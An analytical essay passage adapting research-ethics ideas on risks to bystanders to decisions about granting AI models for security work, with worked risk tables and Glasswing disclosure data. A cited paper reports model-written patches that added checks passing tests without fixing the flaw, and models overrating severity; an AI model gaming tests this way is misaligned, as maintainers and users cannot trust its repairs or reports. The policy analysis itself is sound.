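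The main objection to having IRBs consider non-subjects is "mission creep". IRBs already deal with matters at the edge of their job, such as financial conflicts of interest and ethics training, and critics fear that each addition leaves less time for protecting subjects. SACHRP accepts that the burden is real but denies that it justifies ignoring non-subjects. It points out that many IRBs already consider them routinely and that the regulations don't forbid it. To limit the extra work, SACHRP would have IRBs look only at risks to non-subjects that are more than minimal, and judge them by likelihood, size, foreseeability and how directly the research causes them. Where an institution already has a radiation or biosafety committee, the IRB could rely on that committee's review.

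This answers a complaint about workload well, but it is weaker against the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who thinks IRBs are the wrong body for the job however much time they have. His *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007) describes an IRB at the University of Wisconsin that considered a proposal to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient, to keep him alive until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant would have exposed everyone else to a small chance of a new infectious disease. The IRB confined itself to the patient's interests once it had received assurances that other parties knew about the danger to the public.

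Hausman grants that somebody had to consider that danger. But he argues that whether to accept a small chance of an epidemic is a question of public policy, and that IRBs have no way to coordinate their decisions or give the people at risk a say. Similar dangers can arise from research on plants or nanotechnology, which IRBs don't review. Protecting outsiders can also conflict with protecting subjects. Because outsiders haven't consented, they probably need stricter and different protections, but a committee that handled both groups would tend to apply one standard to everyone.

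Some of this matters less for an access programme, because Anthropic and OpenAI already review every applicant for their most permissive tiers and so would not be leaving out half the risky cases. But Hausman's worry about a single standard fully applies. Reviewers who routinely judge whether customers are competent and honest will tend to assume that customers who are both are also safe, even though the firm that crashed the appointment server was competent and honest.

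By the time of OHRP's workshop, Hausman still expected IRBs to do the job badly, but he asked what other institution could do it. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), feared that if IRBs declined, the work would fall to lawyers and risk managers, who would protect the institution even if that meant stopping important research. AI companies are now close to protecting themselves in the same way, since OpenAI's power to suspend a customer exists to protect its own services and business.

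### How much risk without consent

A reviewer who does consider outsiders needs to know how much risk is too much. Research ethics offers three answers.

The strictest standard comes from a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. Most people who catch Zika have no symptoms. It can spread through mosquitoes and sex, and can pass from a pregnant woman to her fetus, where it may cause severe brain damage, as *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* explains. In 2017 the NIH asked a panel of experts whether such a trial could be ethical. The panel thought the volunteers could accept the known risks to themselves, given consent and a period of confinement. But it held that the risk to their sexual partners and future children had to be near zero, because such people generally cannot know about the risk,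 protect themselves or consent. Earlier trials of this kind had usually met that standard, but this one could not because nobody knew how long an infected volunteer could pass on Zika. The panel recommended against going ahead at that time, and the NIH put the trial on hold, according to UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*.

The panel also doubted that the trial's benefits could justify the danger, because the companies developing vaccines did not plan to wait for its results. A more permissive standard than near-zero risk might therefore have stopped the trial too, so the decision does not clearly set a precedent for near-zero risk. Some of the danger also depended on the trial's design. Specialists at the *Fourth Controlled Human Infection Model (CHIM) meeting* in 2023 discussed a later Zika protocol that would enrol only women, and they thought it should start in countries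 where Zika does not normally circulate.

At OHRP's workshop, Holly Fernandez Lynch, a lawyer and bioethicist who had served on the Zika panel, questioned the panel's near-zero limit on risk to bystanders. Under the Common Rule, an IRB can waive a subject's consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life. A near-zero limit would therefore protect bystanders better than subjects who hadn't consented either. Fernandez Lynch saw no reason for this difference and concluded that, if research rules are the right comparison, the limit for both should be minimal risk.

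She then asked whether research rules are the right comparison. People impose risks on strangers all the time, and tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, mostly requires them to take reasonable care. A driver who is careful and still hits someone has not been negligent. Fernandez Lynch said that deciding what is reasonable should involve comparing the interests an activity advances with those it sets back, looking for a less risky way to do it, and asking whether the people at risk could protect themselves. Under this standard, a researcher could sometimes impose more than minimal risk without consent. Which standard should apply depends on whether the risks of research are special. The present system is based on the assumption that they are, but Fernandez Lynch left the question open.

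The choice of limit would affect which penetration tests are allowed. Almost any test of a live hospital system carries some danger, so a near-zero limit would ban nearly all of them and leave the flaws in place for criminals to find. To compare the other two limits, suppose a test has a 2% chance of crashing the appointment server, and 200 patients have appointments the next day. Each patient then has a 2% chance of losing an appointment. If hospitals ordinarily cancel at least 2% of appointments, the risk is minimal, and a reviewer who followed SACHRP's threshold would not examine it further. But the expected loss is four appointments (200 × 0.02), which would be unreasonable if the tester could run the same exploit on a copy of the server for a few hundred dollars.

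A reasonableness standard can therefore be the stricter one, because it can forbid even a small risk that is easy to avoid, though it can also permit a larger risk for a good reason. It also suits security work better, because a reviewer can ask about copies, night-time testing and paper backups without having to decide how much danger ordinary life contains. That is awkward to decide for hospitals, which criminals attack often enough that a generous reader could call almost any outage an ordinary risk.

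Reasonableness is vague, however, and a developer that earns money from access would be interpreting it. It also allows a careful person to harm someone and owe them nothing. Other speakers at OHRP's workshop offered ways to tighten it. Seema Shah, a bioethicist who had chaired the Zika panel, favoured an upper limit on risk however valuable the research, and special caution about unusual risks, because people don't take precautions against a danger they have no reason to expect. Resnik would also ask whether the risk falls unfairly on people who already carry more than their share. An access programme could adopt all of these proposals and, for example, forbid tests that might interrupt emergency care, whatever the benefit.

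Shah and Fernandez Lynch seem to have moved towards a flexible standard. In 2020 they and others proposed conditions for studies that deliberately infect volunteers with the virus that causes COVID-19. The risks to third parties had to be as low as possible, reasonable given the study's value and below an upper limit, but not necessarily near zero.

### Endangering people and using them

All three standards assume that researchers may sometimes endanger people who have not agreed to it. One defence of that assumption is that people have no general right to refuse risks. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, gives the example of a man in an upstairs apartment. Going for a drive would slightly endanger pedestrians, while staying at home would slightly raise the chance that his floor collapses on the neighbour below. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrians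 and the neighbour cannot both have a veto.

Researchers must ask subjects for consent but need not ask everyone a study may put at risk. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, bases this difference on whether researchers use the people involved. They use subjects as a means to get their results, so they normally need consent before exposing a subject to substantial risk. They may also endanger bystanders, but they do not use bystanders to get their results.

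A simple way to apply the distinction is to imagine the person absent. If a vaccine volunteer lives alone, the trial works just as well, and he has no household to infect. Without the volunteer, the researchers lose their data. On this argument, endangering the household is a side effect, which a good enough reason can justify without the household's consent. Exposing the volunteer to the same danger without his consent would be harder to justify, because the researchers would be using his body for their own purposes.

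Many people share this intuition, but one can infer too much from it. Shah told the workshop that she saw no good moral distinction between a third party and a subject who has not consented, and that harm to a third party may be at least as troubling. Whether the researchers were using him makes little difference to a person who falls ill. Hausman adds that a subject who consents knows about the risk and may get something in return, whereas a third party may get neither warning nor compensation.

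These positions are more compatible than they seem. Walen addresses when someone's permission is needed, while Shah and Hausman focus more on what people lose when nobody asks them. A researcher can accept that the household has no veto and still owe it more care because it cannot look after itself.

HIV cure studies show what this care can involve. Researchers ask volunteers to stop taking their medicine to see whether a new treatment controls the virus without it. If the virus returns, a volunteer may infect a partner. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* rejects protecting partners by calling them participants, since being at risk from a study is different from being studied. At the workshop, Donn Colby, who works on such trials, described what one Thai research centre does instead. It screens out volunteers with risky sexual behaviour, counsels the others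 at every visit, and offers their partners counselling and, where appropriate, a referral for preventive drugs. Even so, Colby knew of two cases in which volunteers in such studies had infected regular partners.

The first two measures resemble vetting and monitoring in an access programme, because they work through the person the organisation already deals with. The offer to partners has no equivalent at OpenAI or Anthropic. For the hospital, an equivalent might be for the testing firm to tell reception staff to print the next day's appointments before the test. Staff could then find the patient's scan appointment even if the server went down, and the patient would never need to hear about the test.

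### Applying this to AI access

Walen's argument works quite well for many people whom a security test affects by accident. The hospital's tester gains nothing from the patient's missed scan, and the test would have worked equally well on a day with no appointments. The patient therefore has no strong claim to be asked first, though she does have a claim that the tester take reasonable care, which includes looking for a safer method.

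It works less well for people whose records a customer collects. An analyst who draws a shape around a clinic on a map to find one phone doesn't need data from the neighbours' phones, but still obtains the neighbours' movements. The Virginia father objected to something very similar, and Marianne Elliott, a research administrator for the US Navy, thought he was angriest about not being asked. If the map search were research, the neighbours might well be subjects, because the analyst would be using identifiable information that they had probably given to an app for some other purpose. A developer could usefully ask NHRPAC's questions here about how many people's records the customer will collect, how sensitive the records are, and whether the names can stay hidden until the customer has a reason to look at one.

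The argument does not cover targets. If a man uses an AI model to find the wife who left him, finding her is his purpose, so the effect on her cannot be excused as a side effect. Police who break into a ransomware gang's server also act against the gang on purpose, and they cannot realistically ask for its consent. Research ethics offers little guidance in such cases because it usually relies on consent to justify using people deliberately. It works well only for targets that have agreed, such as the hospital that ordered the test.

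A different set of conditions, more familiar from policing than from medicine, can justify acting against a target who has not agreed. The customer needs lawful authority. The police have it if a court has issued a warrant, but the husband does not, however sincere he is. The action must also be necessary, so the police should not break in if they can get the same evidence from the gang's hosting company. Finally, the harm must be in proportion to what is at stake. The police may be justified in reading a week of a suspect's messages to find a kidnapped child, but not to find someone who sprayed graffiti.

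The Linux study shows how the necessity test applies even when nobody has a warrant. The researchers had a good reason not to warn the maintainers, but it only established that an experiment on real maintainers had to be secret, not that one was needed. A customer who wants to use an exploit secretly should have to explain why they need to use it and why the use must be secret.

A developer is badly placed to judge a warrant or weigh a kidnapping against a suspect's privacy. But it can ask who makes these judgments and whether that person is independent of the customer. Review by a magistrate is better than review by the customer's own head of operations.

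### The rule that would exclude the harm

An AI company that adopted all of research ethics would also adopt the rule against weighing the long-range effects of applying knowledge, which would be very bad for non-users. SACHRP calls the rule a useful boundary and illustrates it with a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The IRB should consider whether publishing the study would stigmatise their families, but not whether the authorities might respond by putting such families under more surveillance, because that is speculative and depends on other people's decisions.

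This may be sensible for an IRB. A paper about aggression can influence policy in many ways, or in none, and a university committee has no special expertise in predicting them. Hausman also points out that the narrow remit makes an already difficult job more manageable. But an AI developer that grants access supplies a capability for a particular customer to use. If the developer ignored the effects of that use, it could consider little beyond its own conduct, such as whether it might store patients' files from a test. Its review would leave out the crashed server, the tracked phone and the stolen records.

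A limit is still necessary because a developer cannot trace every consequence of every approval. SACHRP's idea of causal closeness helps only if a customer's decision does not automatically break the causal chain. In SACHRP's example, a research subject infects a relative, who then has a rare, toxic reaction to an unapproved treatment. SACHRP attributes the infection to the research but the reaction to the treatment. A developer could similarly argue that the tester, not the model, crashed the server.

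The better comparison is with a volunteer who leaves a challenge trial while still infectious. He has a right to leave, and the danger to other people comes from his choice. Fernandez Lynch still held that the researchers must anticipate and plan for this because it is foreseeable. A crash during a penetration test is at least as foreseeable, and the developer approved the customer for that kind of work.

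A workable rule would therefore include harm from the uses the customer describes and from misuse the developer has reason to expect from that customer or that kind of work. It would leave out broader questions, such as how AI will affect the market for penetration testers or whether governments should hold cyber weapons at all. Those questions matter, but reviewing one application is a poor way to settle them. Hausman's point about democratic authority applies even more to a company's review team than to an IRB.

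### People harmed by a refusal

Research ethics is least helpful for dependent people, those whose defenders may or may not get access. An IRB mainly asks whether a study is too dangerous to approve, and gives much less consideration to people who suffer because a study never happened.

Jonathan Herington, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, argued at the workshop that cancelling a challenge trial because it is too risky may leave people who live with the disease at greater risk, since they lose the knowledge the trial would have produced. He thinks people applying standard research ethics miss this because they consider individuals one at a time, and he would instead ask how risks and benefits fall across a whole population. For an access programme, that means recognising that refusing access can also harm people. When a developer turns down the water utility's only security engineer,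 it should record the households she protects as well as the people she might harm.

In at least one case, researchers had to consider people outside their study who depended on a scarce resource. Hammerschmidt described a study of whether bone-marrow transplant patients would do better if all their donated blood came from people who had never had cytomegalovirus, a common infection. The study would have used up almost all the uninfected blood in a community, putting every other transfusion patient there at some risk. The investigators could not realistically ask all those patients for consent, so they moved the study to places where the infection was rare.

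The investigators found those patients by asking who else needed the blood. A developer with a limited number of reviewers and a queue of defenders could similarly ask who else needs its reviewers' time. If a large bank and a small water utility apply in the same week, the order in which the developer reads their applications affects who stays unprotected longer, and the bank probably has other ways to defend itself.

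## Listing the people an application affects and rating the risk to each

A reviewer can easily overlook the households that a small water utility serves, because the application doesn't mention them. A fixed procedure makes this less likely. The reviewer describes the proposed use, lists the non-users it could affect, rates the risk to each group, chooses conditions that would reduce the worst risks, and only then decides. Most of these steps come from research ethics, but an access programme also has to rate the harm that refusing access would do.

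Suppose an independent researcher applies to use a restricted model on a free software library that thousands of programs use to open compressed images. Four volunteers maintain the library in their spare time. The researcher expects to find dozens of security flaws in it.

### Questions for the applicant

In 2018 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and colleagues proposed a standard questionnaire about the risks a study poses to nonparticipants. A standard form prompts people to consider harms they might otherwise miss, and it leaves a record. The Minnesota board that let the Linux experiment proceed had received too little detail about it, and would probably have noticed an empty box under "Who else could this affect?"

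At OHRP's workshop, Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, suggested that the board ask whether a study endangers bystanders and, if so, whether a legitimate and effective system already manages the danger. If none does, the board should make sure the researcher's own plan covers the risk. Similarly, if a hospital already has a committee that schedules risky work on its servers around patient care, the developer can ask for that committee's approval instead of repeating its review.

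For an access programme, the form might look like this.

| Question | The library researcher's answer | How the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| What will you do, to which systems, and for how long? | Scan one library for three months, on my own computer | Compare the answer with monitoring data later |
| Who runs those systems, and have they agreed? | Four volunteers. I haven't asked them | Write to the volunteers |
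| Who relies on the systems? | Anyone whose phone or browser opens these images | Search public code for programs that include the library |
| Whose private information might you see? | Nobody's | Ask where the test images come from |
| What could go wrong for each group, and what would you do about it? | Someone could steal my reports before the volunteers fix the flaws, so I'll encrypt them | Ask the volunteers how many flaws they can fix in a month |
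| Who loses if we refuse? | The library's users, because nobody else is looking for these flaws | Ask the volunteers whether anyone else is |

The researcher has left out the most likely harm, which is the work his reports will create for the volunteers, probably because he thinks of the reports as a favour. The reviewer therefore has to make her own list, which can start with the three kinds of non-user. The volunteers are targets, though only in the mild sense that the hospital was, because he is deliberately testing their code. The library's users are dependent people, because their safety depends on someone well-intentioned finding the flaws before an attacker does. They also belong on the list a second time, as incidentally affected people, because a report could leak and a criminal could use it.

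A better way to list the people affected is to ask who relies on the software, as the Menlo Report recommends for computer services. Kimmelman limited his definition of bystander risk to identifiable people or groups, which would be a mistake here because nobody could name the users of an image library. In May 2026 Anthropic described an exploit, built by its Mythos Preview model, for a since-fixed flaw in wolfSSL, a library that most bank customers will never have heard of. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and then put up a perfect copy of a bank's site.

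### The European assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act contains a similar list. It requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, the duration and frequency of use, the groups it is likely to affect, and the specific harms those groups face. They must explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how anyone can complain. They then send the results to a national authority.

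The duty falls only on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which do not include penetration testing, and it exempts systems that help run critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies. Neither the private firm that tested the hospital nor the developer that approved the firm would have to carry out such an assessment.

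The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of high-risk system, to December 2027 at the latest, so an organisation that may have to comply should check which date is now in force. A developer can use Article 27's headings whichever date applies, but would have to add one for people who would be worse off if the organisation did not use the system, because Article 27 does not require organisations to identify them.

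### Four dimensions of a risk

SACHRP recommends describing a risk to non-subjects by its probability, magnitude, foreseeability and causal proximity. It offers no scale for rating these dimensions, and each needs some adjustment for AI access.

The reviewer should estimate the probability of harm over the whole period of access, because a customer may run the same test many times. If each run of a test has a 1% chance of crashing a server, there is a roughly 40% chance of at least one crash in 50 runs.

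Magnitude covers both how bad the harm is and how far it extends. These are best written down separately, as the harm to the worst-affected person and the number of people affected, because a single figure could be the same whether a thousand people each lost ten minutes or one person lost a week.

Foreseeability is easy to confuse with probability. SACHRP points out that people can foresee an unlikely harm, and that a harm nobody could have predicted may turn out to be common. An IRB considers only foreseeable risks, but a new model may have no record from which to predict them. If an AI agent has never worked on a water utility's control system, the reviewer should mark the risk as unknown rather than low and ask for a trial on a copy of the system.

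Causal proximity is how directly the harm follows from the activity. SACHRP uses it to exclude remote risks. That would not work for AI access, where nearly every harm depends on someone else's decision, but proximity is more useful here for deciding who should take the precaution. The tester is closest to a server crash and should have the backup ready. Both the researcher and the volunteers can protect a report from theft, so they need to agree on how to send it.

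Here is how the reviewer might rate the library.

| Who could suffer, and how | Probability | Magnitude | Foreseeability | Causal proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteers get more reports than they can handle | Near certain if the reports arrive together | Months of unpaid work for four people | High, because other projects have had the same trouble | Direct |
| Criminals attack users with a leaked report | Low for each flaw, much higher for the batch | Anything from a crashed program to stolen files, possibly for millions of people | High | Someone has to steal the report and use it |
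| Criminals attack users with a flaw that nobody reported, because the developer refused access | Unknown | The same | Moderate | Someone has to find the flaw independently |

Scoring each dimension from one to five and multiplying the scores would give a remote chance of a catastrophe (1 × 5) the same rating as a certain annoyance (5 × 1), even though they call for completely different precautions. Where there are real numbers, the reviewer can multiply those. Otherwise, a sentence in each box avoids false precision.

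### Choosing conditions

The ratings show which risks need conditions. At OHRP's workshop, Resnik listed four ways to reduce a risk to third parties, and each has an equivalent in tiered AI access. Researchers can build a precaution into the study, such as private transport home for a patient who has swallowed radioactive iodine. They can ask the participant to protect other people, though Resnik wondered whether it is right to give a patient that job. They can also exclude anyone whose participation would endanger others, or ask the third parties for consent.

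For the library researcher, the first approach might mean limiting how many reports he sends each month, and the last approach would mean asking the volunteers before he starts. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a scanner that takes the last approach, scanning only projects that have joined.

The developer can also grant less access than the applicant wants. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*, reports a test of Anthropic's tiers on simulated multi-stage cyber attacks. The safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts in the Defense Access tier but none in the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34. The developer can therefore give an applicant who only needs to confirm that flaws are real the lower tier, Defense Access, which removes most of the danger to targets with little loss to the people who depend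 on the work.

A still more limited option is to provide results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt a model directly. The company therefore lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't ask for an exploit. Such a service would suit a water utility with one security engineer, who may have no time to learn a new tool and no secure place to run it.

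### Sixty flaws and five repairs a month

How fast the researcher reports flaws can matter as much as whether he gets access. In an illustrative case, he finds 60 flaws and the volunteers can fix five a month. Each flaw he has reported but they have not yet fixed has a 2% chance per month of leaking to an attacker, for instance through a volunteer's hacked email account.

If he reports all 60 at once, five of them stay open for one month, five for two months, and so on up to twelve. Counting one open, reported flaw for one month as a flaw-month, the total is

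$$5 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 12) = 390.$$

If he reports five flaws at the start of each month, each stays open for one month after he reports it, and the total is 60. The expected number of leaks is 390 × 0.02 = 7.8 in the first case and 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 in the second. The first figure falls to about 7.3 if each flaw can leak only once. The volunteers do the same amount of work in both cases.

The main omission here is that attackers may find unreported flaws themselves. Slow reporting doesn't increase that risk in this example, because the volunteers fix five flaws a month under either plan. The library therefore contains unfixed flaws for a total of 390 flaw-months in both. If attackers have a 1% monthly chance of finding each unfixed flaw without help, that adds 3.9 to both totals, making them 11.7 and 5.1. Reporting gradually is still better, though by a smaller ratio.

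The answer can change if early reports speed up the repairs. Suppose the sight of 60 reports persuades a large company to lend the volunteers some developers, and they now fix 15 a month. The library is then clean after four months, with 150 flaw-months instead of 390. Leaked reports cost 3.0 flaws instead of 1.2, but attackers have less time to find the others. If $q$ is their monthly chance of finding each one, the two plans are equal when

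$$3.0 + 150q = 1.2 + 390q,$$

which gives $q$ = 0.75%. Above that, reporting everything at once is better. If the company would lend its developers anyway, it is better still to report 15 a month. The researcher should therefore tell the volunteers early how many flaws there are, which may attract help, and send the details of the worst ones first.

The example also assumes that nobody steals the flaws he is holding back. Under the gradual plan, those flaws spend a total of 330 flaw-months in his files. If he deletes each flaw from his files once he reports it, and his files are as likely to leak as the volunteers' email, both plans lead to an expected 7.8 leaks. A reviewer who requires gradual reporting should therefore also require secure storage.

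Publication deadlines make the pace more important. Researchers often publish a flaw after a fixed time, to pressure maintainers who ignore it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, the default will be 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest, or sooner if a fix comes out. If the library researcher reported all 60 flaws at once, the volunteers would have fixed 15 by day 90, leaving 45 open when the details were published. With a 30-day deadline, 55 would still be open.

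Anthropic can grant a further 14 days to maintainers who are making progress. It also promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending a project large numbers of reports. But the policy covers only flaws that Anthropic finds, not those its customers find. An access programme could require customers to make the same promise about pace.

### The real backlog

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find software flaws. The project has drawn attention to the same problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, and maintainers had released fixes for 629.

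Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower number of fixes, from an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. In the ledger attached to the dashboard, Garrity counted 217 entries marked as fixed, 4,866 reported and still open, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while the 217 includes only those with the status "fixed". Neither number covers what partners such as Microsoft repair privately in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain Garrity's severe tone but does not make the counts wrong.

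By Anthropic's more generous count, the backlog is still growing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recorded 1,596 reports and 97 fixes as of 22 May. From then until November, Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month and maintainers released about 100 fixes a month. Some of the remaining reports are duplicates or false alarms that will never need a fix, but someone has to read each report to know.

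Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool built into a great many devices. According to Poireault, he received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing. Of 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Anthropic's dashboard shows a much better result, with outside security firms confirming 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But those firms have reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 findings, and Anthropic sent 3,225 straight to maintainers without that check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. The 94.2% also includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer sees no need to fix.

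Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many were arriving from all sources. In the worked example, this raises the chance that such a report leaks from 2% a month to 100% on the first day. Public reporting may be reasonable for minor flaws, and it lets other people help. But a project that receives too many reports may stop keeping them confidential, and a reporting plan depends on that confidentiality.

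There is also evidence about the danger that the worked example sets aside. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) records that duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity thinks the number rose because other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, attackers could find them too. So far, VulnCheck knows of only two attacks among the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The 2% in the example is the chance of a leak, and the chance that someone is then attacked is probably much lower.

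One remedy is to attach a finished repair to every report, and Anthropic's policy is to include one where its tools can produce it. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested repairs written by two models from the first half of 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for six serious and complicated flaws. Few repairs met the paper's standard for success, which was to close every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests without dealing with the cause. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws are not a fair sample of the ledger, but maintainers who have to check an unreliable repair may save less time than the sender expects.

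### What a refusal costs

The reviewer can rate a refusal as she rates a grant, by asking how likely it is to lead to harm, how bad the harm would be and how many people it would affect. She also has to ask what else protects those people. A refused applicant can still use the public models, but Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that their safeguards block most cyber work. Refusing the water utility would probably do more harm than refusing a large bank, even though the bank has many more customers, because the bank has other ways to defend itself.

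Refusals matter so much because of a strategy called differential access, which distributes a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Its advocates argue that developers usually base access decisions on how someone might misuse a capability, and pay too little attention to which defenders need it. They would choose defenders by how many others rely on them and how safely they can handle the tool. These criteria often conflict. A rural hospital, for example, may be vital to the people around it but have nobody who can keep a dangerous model secure. In such cases, the advocates suggest providing a service instead, such as having a trusted team run the model and carry out simulated attacks for others.

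Project Glasswing began with organisations that did well on both measures. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) names three of the first to get it. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) later reported that there were about 50 initial partners and that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June. Starting with the makers of widely used software makes sense because one repair at Microsoft protects everyone who installs it. Partners later told Anthropic that they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, although this figure comes from a survey of some of them, and fewer than half disclosed how many they had patched.

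The approach did less for people who rely on software that no partner makes, such as a program written for one county's ambulances. It also affected competition among defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. If a small security firm loses its clients to a rival with Mythos, the clients may be better protected. A reviewer should therefore count the firm's lost income as a harm to dependent people only if the firm's clients were too small or too remote for the rival to want them.

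A refusal can also come from outside the developer. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic not to distribute certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. Techzine reported that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public and halted the wider release of Mythos 5, while some of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, could keep using Mythos Preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but then learned that access was no longer possible.

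Anthropic did not explain who could stay. Techzine inferred that the company was deciding case by case, based on the export rules. If so, the refusal did not depend on how ENISA would have used the model or how many Europeans might have benefited. Anthropic would have had to follow the order even with a written rating, but it could have shown the rating to the government when asking for a licence. Writing the rating might also have led the company to a substitute, such as having an American partner scan software that European utilities rely on and send the repairs to the software's makers.

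In August, Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source projects repair flaws, automate repairs or make whole classes of attack impossible. The fund pays in Claude credits, which are useful to a project that has developers and needs computing. They are less useful to the four volunteers, who lack time, unless the organisation that gets the credits also checks the reports. Anthropic had earlier given $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. For this backlog, a dollar in cash may well do more than a dollar in credits, because it can pay someone to read reports.

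### Whether a refusal only moves the risk

Some people object that refusing access achieves little because the applicant can go elsewhere. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without being vetted, and another company may vet less carefully. Herington described a similar problem in research ethics at OHRP's workshop, where he said that excluding a participant to protect one third party can transfer the risk to another. For example, keeping a child in a poor area out of a study may deprive the child's family of the benefits of taking part.

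The objection is partly right, but it applies to defenders as well as attackers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that anyone the developer refuses will get an equally good tool elsewhere. Refusing a criminal then prevents only a fifth of the harm he would have done with the model, and refusing the water utility deprives its customers of only a fifth of the protection. Because the harm and the protection shrink by the same proportion, the decision stays the same.

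The decision changes if attackers can find a substitute more easily than defenders can, which is plausible. A criminal can download whatever model he likes, whereas a hospital may forbid sending its data to an unknown supplier and lack computers powerful enough to run a large model itself. If the criminal has an 80% chance of finding a substitute and the hospital has a 20% chance, refusing both prevents only 20% of the expected harm from the criminal but removes 80% of the expected benefit to the hospital. This is a good argument for approving ordinary defenders more readily, but not for approving an applicant whom the reviewer has specific reason to distrust.

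A substitute may also be worse or arrive later, and the delay has some value. Anthropic's stated reason for Glasswing was to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models reached the public or criminals. The value of that time depends on how fast they fix them. If maintainers keep releasing about 100 fixes a month, a six-month delay would let them fix about 600 of the more than 4,000 reported open-source flaws that are still open. Paying for more maintainers would get more flaws fixed in each month of delay.

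The decision is harder when a refused customer could go to a less careful supplier. If a borderline customer moves to a company that keeps no records, the people he harms lose the chance that someone will notice. A developer could reasonably prefer to approve him for a lower tier and monitor what he does. But almost any seller of something dangerous can say that someone else would have sold it, and a developer has a financial incentive to believe this. The reviewer should therefore have to name the substitute and check that it can do the job in the application. If an open-weight model can already build the exploit, refusal protects hardly anyone, but if it can't, approval would add a new danger.

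### How ratings go wrong

Applicants who rate the risks of their own work tend to miss the kinds they don't usually think about. *Risk Assessment of Medical Study Procedures* examined documents that researchers had submitted to an ethics committee. The information sheets for participants included an assessment of psychological risks for 21% of invasive physical procedures, 4.6% of noninvasive procedures, and 5.3% of procedures that were not physical at all, where psychological harm might be the main concern. The study suggests that researchers may be more aware of physical risks, or may consider psychological ones less important. Penetration testers are likely to have a similar blind spot. They know a lot about server crashes but may not think to mention how a patient would feel if a stranger opened her psychiatric file.

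People can also overrate a danger that makes their work look important. Cornelißen mentions an analysis, cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. An applicant has a similar incentive to exaggerate what would happen if the developer refused. The reviewer can more safely ask him for facts, such as how many devices use the library, and rate the risk herself. She can also ask the people who would bear the consequences. Similarly, when Anthropic disagrees with maintainers about how serious a flaw is, its policy is generally to accept their view.

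A reviewer might also overlook small harms to many people, such as the hospital's missed appointments. With software, the number of people affected is much larger. If a leaked flaw gives each of five million users a one in 10,000 chance of having their files stolen, the expected number of victims is 500, so the reviewer needs to consider the total as well as the risk to each person.

Rating each application separately can also miss harms that add up across applications. If 200 customers each send curl one report a month, each can truthfully write that the burden on curl's maintainers is small, but the maintainers get 200 reports a month. The developer therefore has to count the reports its customers send to each project, and stop approving more scans of a project whose maintainers have fallen behind. That count would cover only the developer's own customers, so OpenAI and Anthropic would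 have to share their counts to know the whole burden.

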